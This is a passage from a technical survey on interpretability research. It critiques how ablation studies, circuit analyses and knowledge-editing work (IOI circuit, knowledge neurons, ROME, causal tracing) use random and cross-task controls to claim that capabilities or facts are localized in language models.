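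### Tasks in the same format

Many of these difficulties shrink when all the tasks share a format. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied the same kind of search to the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, each of which has 1,000 sentence pairs. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they used half the pairs to find the 1% of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, then ablated those units and tested the model on the other half.

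Accuracy on the phenomenon fell by an average of 7.61 points for grammar units, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop varied widely between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, but DeepSeek lost only 0.76, and the average without Gemma and Mistral is 3.9. The evidence for grammar units is therefore strong in two models and fairly weak in the rest.

The search was very consistent. The units it found in the two halves of the data overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. To check that the search wasn't just picking unusually active units every time, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" and searched again. The overlap dropped to 1.03%, almost exactly the level expected by chance.

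Different phenomena mostly had different units, but phenomena involving the same kind of agreement shared many. The sets for agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") shared 68.9% of their units with one another and 10.1% with the sets for other kinds of phenomenon. For agreement between subjects and verbs, the figures were 40.3% and 9.5%. So the relevant "task" may be agreement in general rather than any one rule, and a researcher who used one kind of agreement as the control for another would underestimate how specific the units are. One unit in Gemma belonged to the sets for 52 of the 67 phenomena, and presumably does something more general than any of these rules.

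BLiMP suits tests for double dissociations because every phenomenon has the same number of items, the same scoring and the same chance level. A researcher could ablate the units for one phenomenon and test the model on another, then do the reverse. The units for the other phenomenon would also be a stricter control than random units, because the same search selected them and they are more likely to be about as active as the target units. Ceiling effects would remain a problem because the intact model's accuracy differs between phenomena, though log-odds would help.

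### Five heads and school mathematics

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* provides the clearest evidence for a specific loss. It used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to identify five heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing them does about as much general harm as removing five random heads, but lowers the GSM8K score by 40.6 points instead of 6.0.

GSM8K is more fragile than the four general benchmarks, as one might expect, since it requires several steps of written working and the others are multiple choice. Damaging random heads lowered the general average by only about 1.1 points and GSM8K by nearly six times as much. But fragility does not explain roughly 35 of the 40.6 points. The random results had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, which is far too small to account for the gap.

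The compressed-sensing study used a separate set of simple sums to find a group of heads. Removing them lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points but the general average by only 0.16. Removing only two of them, in layers 15 and 16, lowered GSM8K by 35 points. Earlier research on how the model does arithmetic had independently identified the same two heads, and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Generic damage wouldn't explain why two different methods identified these heads, or why the heads have roles suited to arithmetic.

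However, the general average is a weaker control than it appears, because the study excluded "universal heads", whose removal harms several tasks, from the task-specific sets. Some of the remaining heads' specificity therefore comes from that filter. Removing one universal head in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks, and its answers became repetitive or degenerate. It answered every programming problem in one benchmark with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime.

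This kind of damage isn't always so obvious from the scores. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing a single universal head lowered the score on code by 44.5 points and the general average by only 1.9. It also lowered the mathematics score by 19.7 points, which shows that the damage wasn't specific to code. Removing the five heads selected for code lowered the score on a code benchmark by 36.0 points and the general average by 2.2. Without the mathematics result, the universal head would therefore look at least as specific to code as the heads selected for it. A cross-task control should include tasks that resemble the target in length and format, as well as a range of general ones.

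The same study reports a similar case with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced WMDP scores to about the 25% expected from guessing and left the average of three general benchmarks intact. It also reduced scores to about 25% on MMLU, which asks harmless academic questions in much the same format. The head therefore seems to help the models answer multiple-choice questions about knowledge on any subject. Without the MMLU result, it could easily have been mistaken for a head that stores hazardous knowledge.

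The study selected separate heads for mathematics, code, swearing and rhyming, so its results could include several double dissociations. For mathematics and code, disabling the mathematics heads would have to hurt mathematics more than disabling the code heads does, and disabling the code heads would have to hurt code more. If disabling each set hurts its own task and causes only a small general loss, the single dissociations are more convincing, but this doesn't establish a double dissociation.

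### When the choice of units hardly matters

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* obtained a very different result. The study gave LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, a picture-naming test used with stroke patients. It added noise to one layer at a time, testing 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units affected and noise strength, each with 50 random choices of units. A classifier sorted the model's answers into seven categories, including correct names, words with a related meaning ("corn" for peas), made-up words and no answer.

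For 97.8% of 278 patients, at least one setting had a best run that matched the patient's counts in six or more of the seven categories, within a tolerance based on how much people vary when they retake the test. That figure is higher because the search was very large. Taking the median over the 50 choices of units, instead of the best, reduced it to 55.8%.

The study then repeated 20 of the runs for each setting, adding noise to the units most involved in naming instead of to random ones. By the median measure, noise in the selected units matched 58.3% of patients, and noise in equally large random sets matched 59.4%. So noise in random units can produce a detailed pattern of errors like an individual patient's.

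Severity explains much of the pattern. Moderate noise tended to produce words with related meanings, and heavier noise produced made-up words or no answer. Accuracy also depended on the layer, averaging 20.2% with noise in the first layer and 71.9% with noise in the last. Two ablations of different severity could therefore produce different kinds of error, even if neither removed a specialised system.

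But the comparison couldn't have detected much of an advantage for the selected units. The settings affected between 10% and 100% of the units in a layer. At 50%, a random set contains about half of the selected units, and at 100% the two sets are identical. The choice of units also mattered more in the study for zeroing than for noise. The result is good evidence that which units are damaged matters little when the damage is widespread and noisy. It doesn't conflict with evidence that five particular heads out of 1,024 matter a great deal for arithmetic.

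In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll and colleagues found that the effects of damage depended somewhat on which part of the model they damaged. They zeroed between a quarter and all of one weight matrix in one layer, in five models with about a billion parameters each, and collected 112,426 answers to 20 prompts. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check each answer for 21 symptoms of aphasia. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after damage to attention and in 59.4% after damage to MLP blocks, so the overall severity was similar.

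Attention damage and MLP damage produced different mixes of symptoms. For example, when Roll and colleagues compared matched conditions, MLP damage produced 2.7 percentage points more answers with unclear meaning. The distance between the two mixes, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in all 21 symptoms, was 3.73 points (95% interval 2.45 to 5.66), and still 3.21 after they removed differences in the overall number of symptoms. These effects are real but small. The distance is about the same as the change from one level of severity to the next, and a classifier that had to tell attention damage from MLP damage in an unfamiliar model was right only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

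Roll and colleagues also matched individual cases of MLP and attention damage on KL divergence from the intact model. The median distance between the matched symptom profiles was 28.3 points. Single cases are noisy, so this is weaker evidence than its size relative to 3.73 suggests. With 20 prompts, one extra answer with a symptom changes that symptom's rate by 5 points. Two cases of attention damage with equal KL would also differ from each other, so only the distance beyond that amount would be evidence of a difference between attention and MLP blocks.

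They also found that symptoms involving grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, while those involving word sounds and fluency peaked after damage around 60% of the way through the network. This resembles a double dissociation, but early damage was also more severe overall, and the picture-naming results show that severity alone can change the kind of error. The peaks are also relative to each symptom's own maximum, and sound-related symptoms occurred in only about 0.2% of all answers, so their peak represents very few cases.

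Roll and colleagues found that targeted damage differed from random damage on some measures but not others. Removing targeted attention matrices from Gemma-3-1B-IT shortened its answers far more than random removals did, but 80% of answers had at least one symptom after the targeted removal and 83% did after the random one. When a different model rescored the answers for ten of the symptoms, it found at least one in 20% of answers after the targeted removal, 17% after the random removal and 20% from the intact model. The symptom test, which researchers adapted from a clinical one to suit text-only models, barely distinguished a nearly mute model from an intact one, so equal symptom scores are weak evidence that two ablations did the same harm.

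## Do published circuits pass these controls?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether what remains behaves like the whole model, a property called faithfulness. This test has no control set, so a faithful circuit may matter no more to the task than random components do, or may matter just as much to other tasks.

### The indirect-object circuit

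In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked backwards from the output to trace how GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the replacement reach only the final logits. If this clearly changed the margin between the two names, they added the head to the circuit. They then looked for earlier heads that influence those heads, and so on towards the input.

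The circuit Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads, or 18% of the model's 144. They give its size as 1.1% because they count each head separately at every token position. Some of the heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name-movers copy the remaining name. The circuit also relies on the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left intact when testing it. The model can't do the task without the MLP blocks after the first layer.

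With the other heads mean-ablated, the average margin stayed within 0.46 logits of the intact model's 3.56, so the circuit was 87% faithful. But if a model has two copies of a mechanism, a circuit containing only one of them will pass this test. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. For every subset $K$ of the circuit $C$, removing $K$ from the circuit and removing it from the whole model $M$ should have similar results:

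$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0$$

Here $F$ is the average margin. The difference was small after removing random subsets or whole groups of similar heads. The worst subset found by search gave a difference of 3.09 logits, 87% of the intact margin.

"Interpretability in the Wild" compared its full circuit with a smaller hand-picked one rather than a random one. The smaller circuit lacked the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer, yet it came within 0.1 logits of the intact model, closer than the full circuit did. Removing random subsets of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete, but the two did about equally badly when a search looked for the worst-case subsets. A high faithfulness score is therefore poor evidence that a circuit contains everything the model uses.

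### Scores that depend on the test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in testing a circuit, including the replacement value, the token positions to ablate, and whether to ablate a component's whole output or only one of its connections. No two of the seven papers it compares made the same six choices. The IOI circuit, for example, is defined by its connections, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating whole heads.

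Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit and two others with small, reasonable-looking variations in method, and the faithfulness scores often changed significantly. They conclude that published scores reflect both the circuits and the researchers' choices of method.

Some choices even change what the circuit has to do. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the prompts being averaged. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so averaging over IOI prompts would preserve the signal that a name is repeated, and a circuit that couldn't detect repetition might still pass. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over prompts with three different names. They averaged separately for each sentence template, so the ablated heads still supplied information about grammar. Their 87% therefore measures how well the circuit picks the right name when the rest of the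 model supplies that information.

### A hundred random circuits

Shi and colleagues tested published circuits against random ones in 2024. They took six circuits. Researchers had built two of these into small models by hand, and had discovered the other four in trained transformers:

- the IOI circuit
- the induction circuit
- the greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year
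- the Docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function

Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each comparison. They built each circuit from random walks through the model's graph from input to output, adding paths until it had the number of connections they wanted. Connections chosen individually at random would make a poor comparison, because most of them would not be part of a complete path from input to output.

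Their test of partial necessity checks whether knocking out the published circuit changes the model's performance more than knocking out a random circuit does, at least 90% of the time. To pass at the 5% significance level, knocking out the published circuit must have a larger effect than knocking out at least 96 of the 100 random circuits. They ran the test with two pools of random circuits, one from the part of the model outside the published circuit and one from the whole model. The table also includes two stricter tests. A circuit passes the independence test if, after it is knocked out, the model's performance shows no detectable relation to its original performance. It passes the minimality test if none of its connections is detectably unnecessary.

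| Circuit | Beats random circuits from the rest of the model | Beats random circuits from the whole model | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IOI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Greater-than | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Docstring | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Both hand-built circuits passed the stricter tests, which suggests that the tests work. Removing any of the four discovered circuits does more harm than removing random circuits from the rest of the model, so their connections matter more than the others. Only Docstring failed when the random circuits were drawn from the whole model.

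That failure doesn't necessarily count against the circuit. Suppose a model has 100 connections, a task needs ten of them, and removing any one of the ten stops the model from doing the task. A researcher correctly identifies all ten. Removing ten of the other 90 never affects the task, so the circuit beats every random set drawn from those 90. But about two thirds of the random sets drawn from all 100 contain at least one of the ten, and removing any of these sets does just as much harm as removing the circuit, so the circuit fails that comparison. Shi and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind. It fits Docstring, which passed the minimality test, although the induction circuit also passed that test and still beat random sets drawn from the whole model.

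The choice of pool for random circuits should therefore depend on the claim. Drawing them from the rest of the model tests whether the published circuit's connections matter more than the others. If they come from the whole model, the comparison tests whether removing a circuit chosen at random could do as much damage, which is harder to rule out when the model is small and the published circuit takes up much of it.

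Shi and colleagues also enlarged the random circuits to see when removing one would do more harm than removing the published circuit. They tried a form of patching called symmetric token replacement, which fills each removed connection with its value from a similar prompt in which key words have changed. With this method, removing a random circuit never did more harm for IOI and greater-than, even when they knocked out the entire model. With zero ablation, larger random circuits did more harm, as expected.

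A likely reason is that replacing everything makes the model answer the other prompt as it normally would. Replacing only the circuit mixes signals from the two prompts, which can push the score further from its usual value than a coherent answer to the other prompt does. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit cannot be judged by the harm from a knockout alone, especially with this method.

They also found that the published circuits contain unnecessary parts. Removing about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, or a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, left that circuit's faithfulness about the same.

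### One task's circuit against another's

Shi and colleagues tested each circuit only on its own task, so their results don't measure specificity. Li and Subramani tested both properties on six tasks in five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B. The tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a short passage, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions.

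Tracing all these circuits by hand would be impractical, so they scored components automatically. The scoring starts from a pair of prompts, such as two sums with different answers. If a component's activation is $a(x)$ on the original prompt and $a(x')$ on the altered one, the effect of swapping one for the other is roughly

$$\big(a(x') - a(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

where $L$ measures the model's preference for the right answer. One method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The other, RelP, replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations before calculating it. For each prompt, Li and Subramani kept the 10% of components with the largest scores. A task's circuit consists of the components that they kept for at least half of its prompts.

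They compare each circuit $S$ with what they call a capacity-conserved control, $R$, which is a size-matched control from outside the circuit, matched by type. Necessity is the difference in accuracy after the two ablations, as a share of the intact model's accuracy:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(R\ \text{removed}) - \mathrm{acc}(S\ \text{removed})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit. The specificity gap is how much more task $A$ suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing the other five tasks' circuits, on average:

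$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

They ran the whole procedure once on heads and MLP blocks and again on single MLP neurons. These are the averages over tasks and models:

| Units | Scoring method | Necessity | Gap, zero ablation (points) | Gap, mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
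| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. The gap between the two averages 5.4 points under RelP, but almost all of that comes from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. The other three models average 0.1. For circuits made of neurons, the gap is large with both scoring methods.

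The average gap is a better measure than it may look. Suppose that each drop is a sum of three parts:

$$\Delta_A^B = f_A + d_B + s_A^B$$

Here $f_A$ is the fragility of task $A$, $d_B$ is the general harm from removing circuit $B$, and $s_A^B$ is the effect specific to the pair. Every drop in a task's gap includes the same $f_A$, so fragility cancels. The general harm $d_B$ doesn't cancel within one task, but it does cancel in the average over all six, where each $d_B$ appears once with a plus sign and five times with a factor of $-\tfrac{1}{5}$. Neither a fragile task nor an unusually destructive circuit can produce an average gap of 29.4 points as long as these terms add, which they stop doing when scores reach the floor.

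The gap for a single task is less reliable, because the circuits differ so much in size. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG found about 6,900 neurons for the colour question, while the other tasks' circuits averaged about 1,200, so part of that task's gap could come from removing more neurons. The hard ARC questions are a more convincing case. Their circuit has only about 170 neurons, and removing it reduced the model's accuracy on them by more than half. The other tasks' circuits averaged about 2,600 neurons, but removing any one of them reduced that accuracy by at most 31%.

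### Too few MLP blocks for a control

The necessity of 0.56 for heads and MLP blocks is harder to interpret, because EAP-IG selects so many MLP blocks. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so a matched control would need 24 others, and only two are left. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28, leaving none. By Li and Subramani's counts, all 30 of the EAP-IG circuits at this size contain more than half of their model's MLP blocks, so a matched control is impossible for any of them. Li and Subramani don't explain what the control consisted of in these cases.

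If heads replaced the missing MLP blocks, the control was much too mild, because an MLP block is far larger than a head. Part of the 0.56 would then reflect only that MLP blocks matter more than heads. The RelP results give some support to this suspicion. In the two Gemma models, RelP's circuits contain at most about half the blocks, so a matched control is possible. Across those two models and the base Llama model, necessity under RelP averaged less than 0.1. But RelP also selects different components, so the control may not be the only reason for the difference.

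The control is also hard to repair. Drawing its blocks from the whole model doesn't help, since any 24 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks include at least 22 of the 24 in the circuit. Matching on general loss would be pointless, because a model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks can hardly predict text. A smaller circuit is more practical. If Li and Subramani keep 5% of Gemma's components instead of 10%, a circuit has about 11 MLP blocks, which leaves 15 for the control.

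Even then, a few random draws may not be enough. A May 2026 version of the paper used a different scoring method and kept only components that recurred in at least 97% of prompts. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, it reported a necessity of −0.68 for 10% circuits, 1.01 for 20% and 0.07 for 30%. The negative value means removing the random set did far more harm than removing the circuit. With so few blocks, the result probably depends heavily on which ones the random set includes.

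The small number of MLP blocks also explains much of the overlap between circuits. Li and Subramani measure overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two random sets, each with 10% of a model's components, would overlap by about 5%. In Gemma, any two tasks' EAP-IG circuits overlapped by 62% to 100%, and the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. But two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 must overlap by at least 85%, so 5% is the wrong baseline for circuits made almost entirely of MLP blocks. Li and Subramani acknowledge this constraint.

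A specificity gap near zero is therefore almost inevitable at this scale. If two tasks have identical circuits, removing either circuit must lower accuracy on a given task by the same amount. If the circuits differ, removing either one still removes most of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves it little ability to do anything. In the May version, removing the easy ARC questions' own circuit from Llama-3.2-3B lowered accuracy on them by 56 to 58 points, and removing other tasks' circuits lowered it by 56 to 57, whether the circuits contained 5% or 30% of the components. Because the drop stayed nearly the same as the circuits grew, accuracy had probably already fallen to the guessing rate.

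Addition is the exception, and it shows that whole components can be specific when circuits are small enough to differ from one another. At 1% of components (three MLP blocks in Gemma), the addition circuit was specific in most of the five models. In the Gemma models, its blocks were mostly in the last few layers, while the other tasks' blocks were mostly earlier.

The May version also reports the effect of removing components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, this lowered accuracy by about 83 points on addition and about 18 points on other tasks. Accuracy could fall further on addition because its answers aren't multiple choice. But removing the components that the circuits shared lowered accuracy on the other tasks by about 38 points, so it could have fallen by more than 18.

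### Smaller units

An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons. The neuron results suggest that different tasks use different neurons in the same block, which a circuit that can only include or exclude the whole block will miss. Neuron circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 19%, except for the two halves of ARC, which overlapped by 35% to 56%. Matching a control to a neuron circuit is also easy, because a circuit in Gemma contains about 1% of the neurons on average, leaving plenty for the control. Necessity was still about 0.5 for the neuron circuits.

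Researchers had often avoided tracing circuits through neurons, partly because they expected the circuits to be too large to be useful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the size was largely due to method. Much of the earlier work had used the outputs of MLP blocks, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP scoring, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement. But Arora and colleagues measured both on the same task, so the scores don't show whether the 200 neurons matter for anything else.

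Li and Subramani also tried sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. The gap was 28.3% of intact accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, but the feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits. Using features therefore made the circuits smaller without making them more specific.

Neuron circuits are only partly specific, though. In Gemma 2 2B, removing another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on addition, the colour question and the two ARC tasks by 26% to 31%. When Li and Subramani kept 30% of the neurons in the circuits instead of 10%, the average gap over the five models shrank from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP. Larger circuits presumably include more neurons that are needed for many tasks.

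The two scoring methods also select different neurons for the same task. Their circuits overlapped by more than 30% only for addition. Since both sets of circuits are about equally necessary and specific, neither set is likely to include everything the model uses.

### Shared machinery

A component that many tasks share may still do a specific job. Li and Subramani raise this objection to their own framing. They say models may learn general-purpose mechanisms, such as induction heads, and finding those could be as valuable as finding a circuit for each task. They cite work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on GPT-2 Medium, in which the circuits for IOI and for a question about coloured objects shared 78% of their heads. Both tasks involve copying a word from the text, so it makes sense that they share heads. Addition and science questions have no obvious connection, yet their circuits overlapped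 about as much in the models Li and Subramani tested.

Overlap alone can't distinguish a reusable component from one the model needs to work at all. Li and Subramani therefore examined what three heads in Llama-3.2-3B, shared by all six tasks, attend to. A head in layer 4 gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which is common in heads that have nothing useful to retrieve. A head in layer 15 gives 74% to the body of the prompt, and much of that goes to the words that determine the answer. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the "true" and "false" values in Boolean logic, and 47% to the names in IOI. The third head, in layer 9, falls between these two.

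The layer-15 head looks like a reusable tool for retrieving relevant words, while the layer-4 head looks more like general infrastructure. But attention shows only where a head reads from. A researcher could test the layer-15 head's role by ablating it and comparing the drop in performance on tasks that require finding a word in the prompt with the drop on equally fragile tasks that don't.

### Which claims were too strong?

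Circuits' specificity to a task has been overstated more than their necessity for it. The four discovered circuits that Shi and colleagues tested all matter more than the rest of their models, and three of them also beat random circuits drawn from the whole model. Wang and colleagues never claimed that their heads worked only on IOI, and noted that some were induction heads, already known from other settings. Readers overstate specificity when they take "the circuit for addition" to mean components dedicated to addition. For circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks, Li and Subramani's results mostly contradict that reading, although their method could hardly have confirmed it.

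The IOI and greater-than circuits both failed the independence and minimality tests, so claims that they are complete or contain no unneeded components were also too strong. The clearest doubt about necessity concerns the 0.56 figure for EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks, because no matched control was available.

Ablation can also understate how necessary a circuit is. When Li and Subramani removed the 256 sparse-autoencoder features that IOI prompts had in common, Gemma 2 2B still got every answer right, so the circuit seemed unnecessary. But removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name change from prompt to prompt. A circuit made only of shared components therefore leaves out the features that pick out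 the name.

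## Did knowledge-editing research show where facts are stored?

Knowledge-editing researchers have claimed that a model stores a single fact in a particular place, which is a narrower claim than circuit-tracing researchers make. Their main evidence comes from editing a few neurons or one weight matrix. When the model then answers "Rome" instead of "Paris", they conclude that the old answer was stored there. This inference needs a control as much as a removal experiment does, and the control is to make the same edit in a different place. When researchers ran that control fact by fact, edits in other places often worked about as well.

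### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a handful of neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, an early model with 36,864 neurons that fills in missing words. Their search had four steps:

1. Take about nine wordings of the fact with the answer left blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __".
2. Give every neuron an attribution score on each wording.
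3. Keep the neurons that score at least 20% of the highest score.
4. Keep only those that recur in most of the wordings (70% to begin with), adjusting this share until facts have two to five neurons on average.

The score adds up the gradient of the right answer's probability $P$ as the neuron rises from zero to its normal value $\bar w$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

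The search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Zeroing their activations lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. As a control, Dai and colleagues ran the same search but scored each neuron by its activation. Zeroing the neurons found this way lowered the probability by only 1.47%.

This result is less impressive because a neuron's score, by the second equality in the formula, is the amount by which the probability falls when that neuron alone is set to zero. The test therefore zeroed neurons that had been chosen because zeroing them lowers the probability, while the control neurons had not been chosen this way.

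The evidence is better that the neurons matter mainly for their own fact, which the search did not guarantee. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared only 0.09 neurons on average. Dai and colleagues also erased the 20 neurons most often linked to one relation. Perplexity rose by between 37% and 141% on that relation, and by between 1% and 10% on other relations. However, they tested only four relations and did not compare the results with erasing 20 random neurons. The intact model's perplexity on birthplaces was already 1,450, which would mean it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 1 in 1,450, so there was little knowledge for the erasure to remove.

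In another experiment, Dai and colleagues did use random neurons as a control. They tried to replace one answer with another by changing the vectors that neurons write to the residual stream, which succeeded for 34.4% of facts with knowledge neurons and 0.0% with random ones. But the model multiplies each vector by its neuron's activation, so changing the vector of a nearly inactive neuron has almost no effect. Very active neurons would have been a harder control, but Dai and colleagues used them only in the experiments that zeroed or doubled activations.

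*Capability Localization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later included a random control for zeroing. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, zeroing the located neurons lowered the probability of the target answer for 72.4% of facts, while zeroing equally many random neurons lowered it for 82.6%. A drop alone is therefore poor evidence that the zeroed neurons store the fact. But these figures count every drop equally, whatever its size, so they don't contradict the 29% drop in BERT.

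Huang and colleagues also found that two wordings of the same fact shared only 37.3% of their located neurons (their introduction gives 27.5%), which they take as proof that the method fails. This overlap is low for a method meant to find where a fact is stored, but it is far more than chance would produce, because the search picks only about 15 neurons out of several hundred thousand.

Some later work reports harm to other facts as well as to the target fact. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compares search methods on both measures. The method that did the least harm to other knowledge also suppressed the target less, which suggests that the neurons it found had little to do with any particular fact.

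### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in layers instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
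3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back a saved activation $v$ at one token and layer.

If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,v}$ are the probabilities of the right answer in the three runs, the share of the lost probability that $v$ restores is

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{*,v} - P_*}{P - P_*}$$

Meng and colleagues averaged the numerator alone over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6.

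Causal tracing needs no random control, because it tests every token and layer. But a restored activation carries whatever earlier layers have written, so tracing shows where information is present during the run, which may not be where the weights store it. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this by freezing the MLP outputs in their corrupted state. Restoring an early layer then had little effect, which suggests that its effect normally depends on the middle MLP blocks.

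To test whether those blocks store facts, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP block as a memory that turns a key, the neuron activations for a subject, into a value, the block's output. ROME computes a key $k_*$ for the subject by averaging over texts that end with its name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and changes the matrix to

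$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and of all the changes with that result, this one disturbs other keys least.

After editing, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 100.0% of 7,500 false facts from the CounterFact dataset, and for 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports that MEMIT, a successor that spreads each edit over several layers, can edit up to 10,000 facts.

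These results show that ROME edits well, but $v_*$ comes from an optimiser that searches for any output that produces the new answer, and it might find one in many places. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every layer and at various tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best around layer 18, roughly where the tracing effects were strong. So they ran the control, but only on averages over many facts. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, which allowed for the outcome that later caused problems.

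### The same edit in another layer

If editing works because it reaches the stored fact, then a fact whose tracing effect is strong at layer 17 should be easier to edit at that layer than one whose effect is strong at layer 5. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They used ROME to edit each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest rise possible. They measured the tracing effect as the fraction above, with five neighbouring MLP outputs restored at once.

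Edit success averaged 99% at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Edits worked even for the many facts whose strongest tracing effects were well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where tracing suggested that the fact was present. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers.

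Hase and colleagues then found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success (measured by $R^2$), the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

Part of this is a ceiling effect. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to explain, and the choice of layer presumably accounts mostly for the poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with rewordings, similar subjects, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these goals and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much of the variation unexplained, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the researchers made a model give the right answer despite noise in the subject,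 a task that closely copies causal tracing and has no practical use.

In a smaller check, Huang and colleagues edited facts at every layer of GPT-J and also report similar performance away from the located layer.

### Overriding a fact from elsewhere

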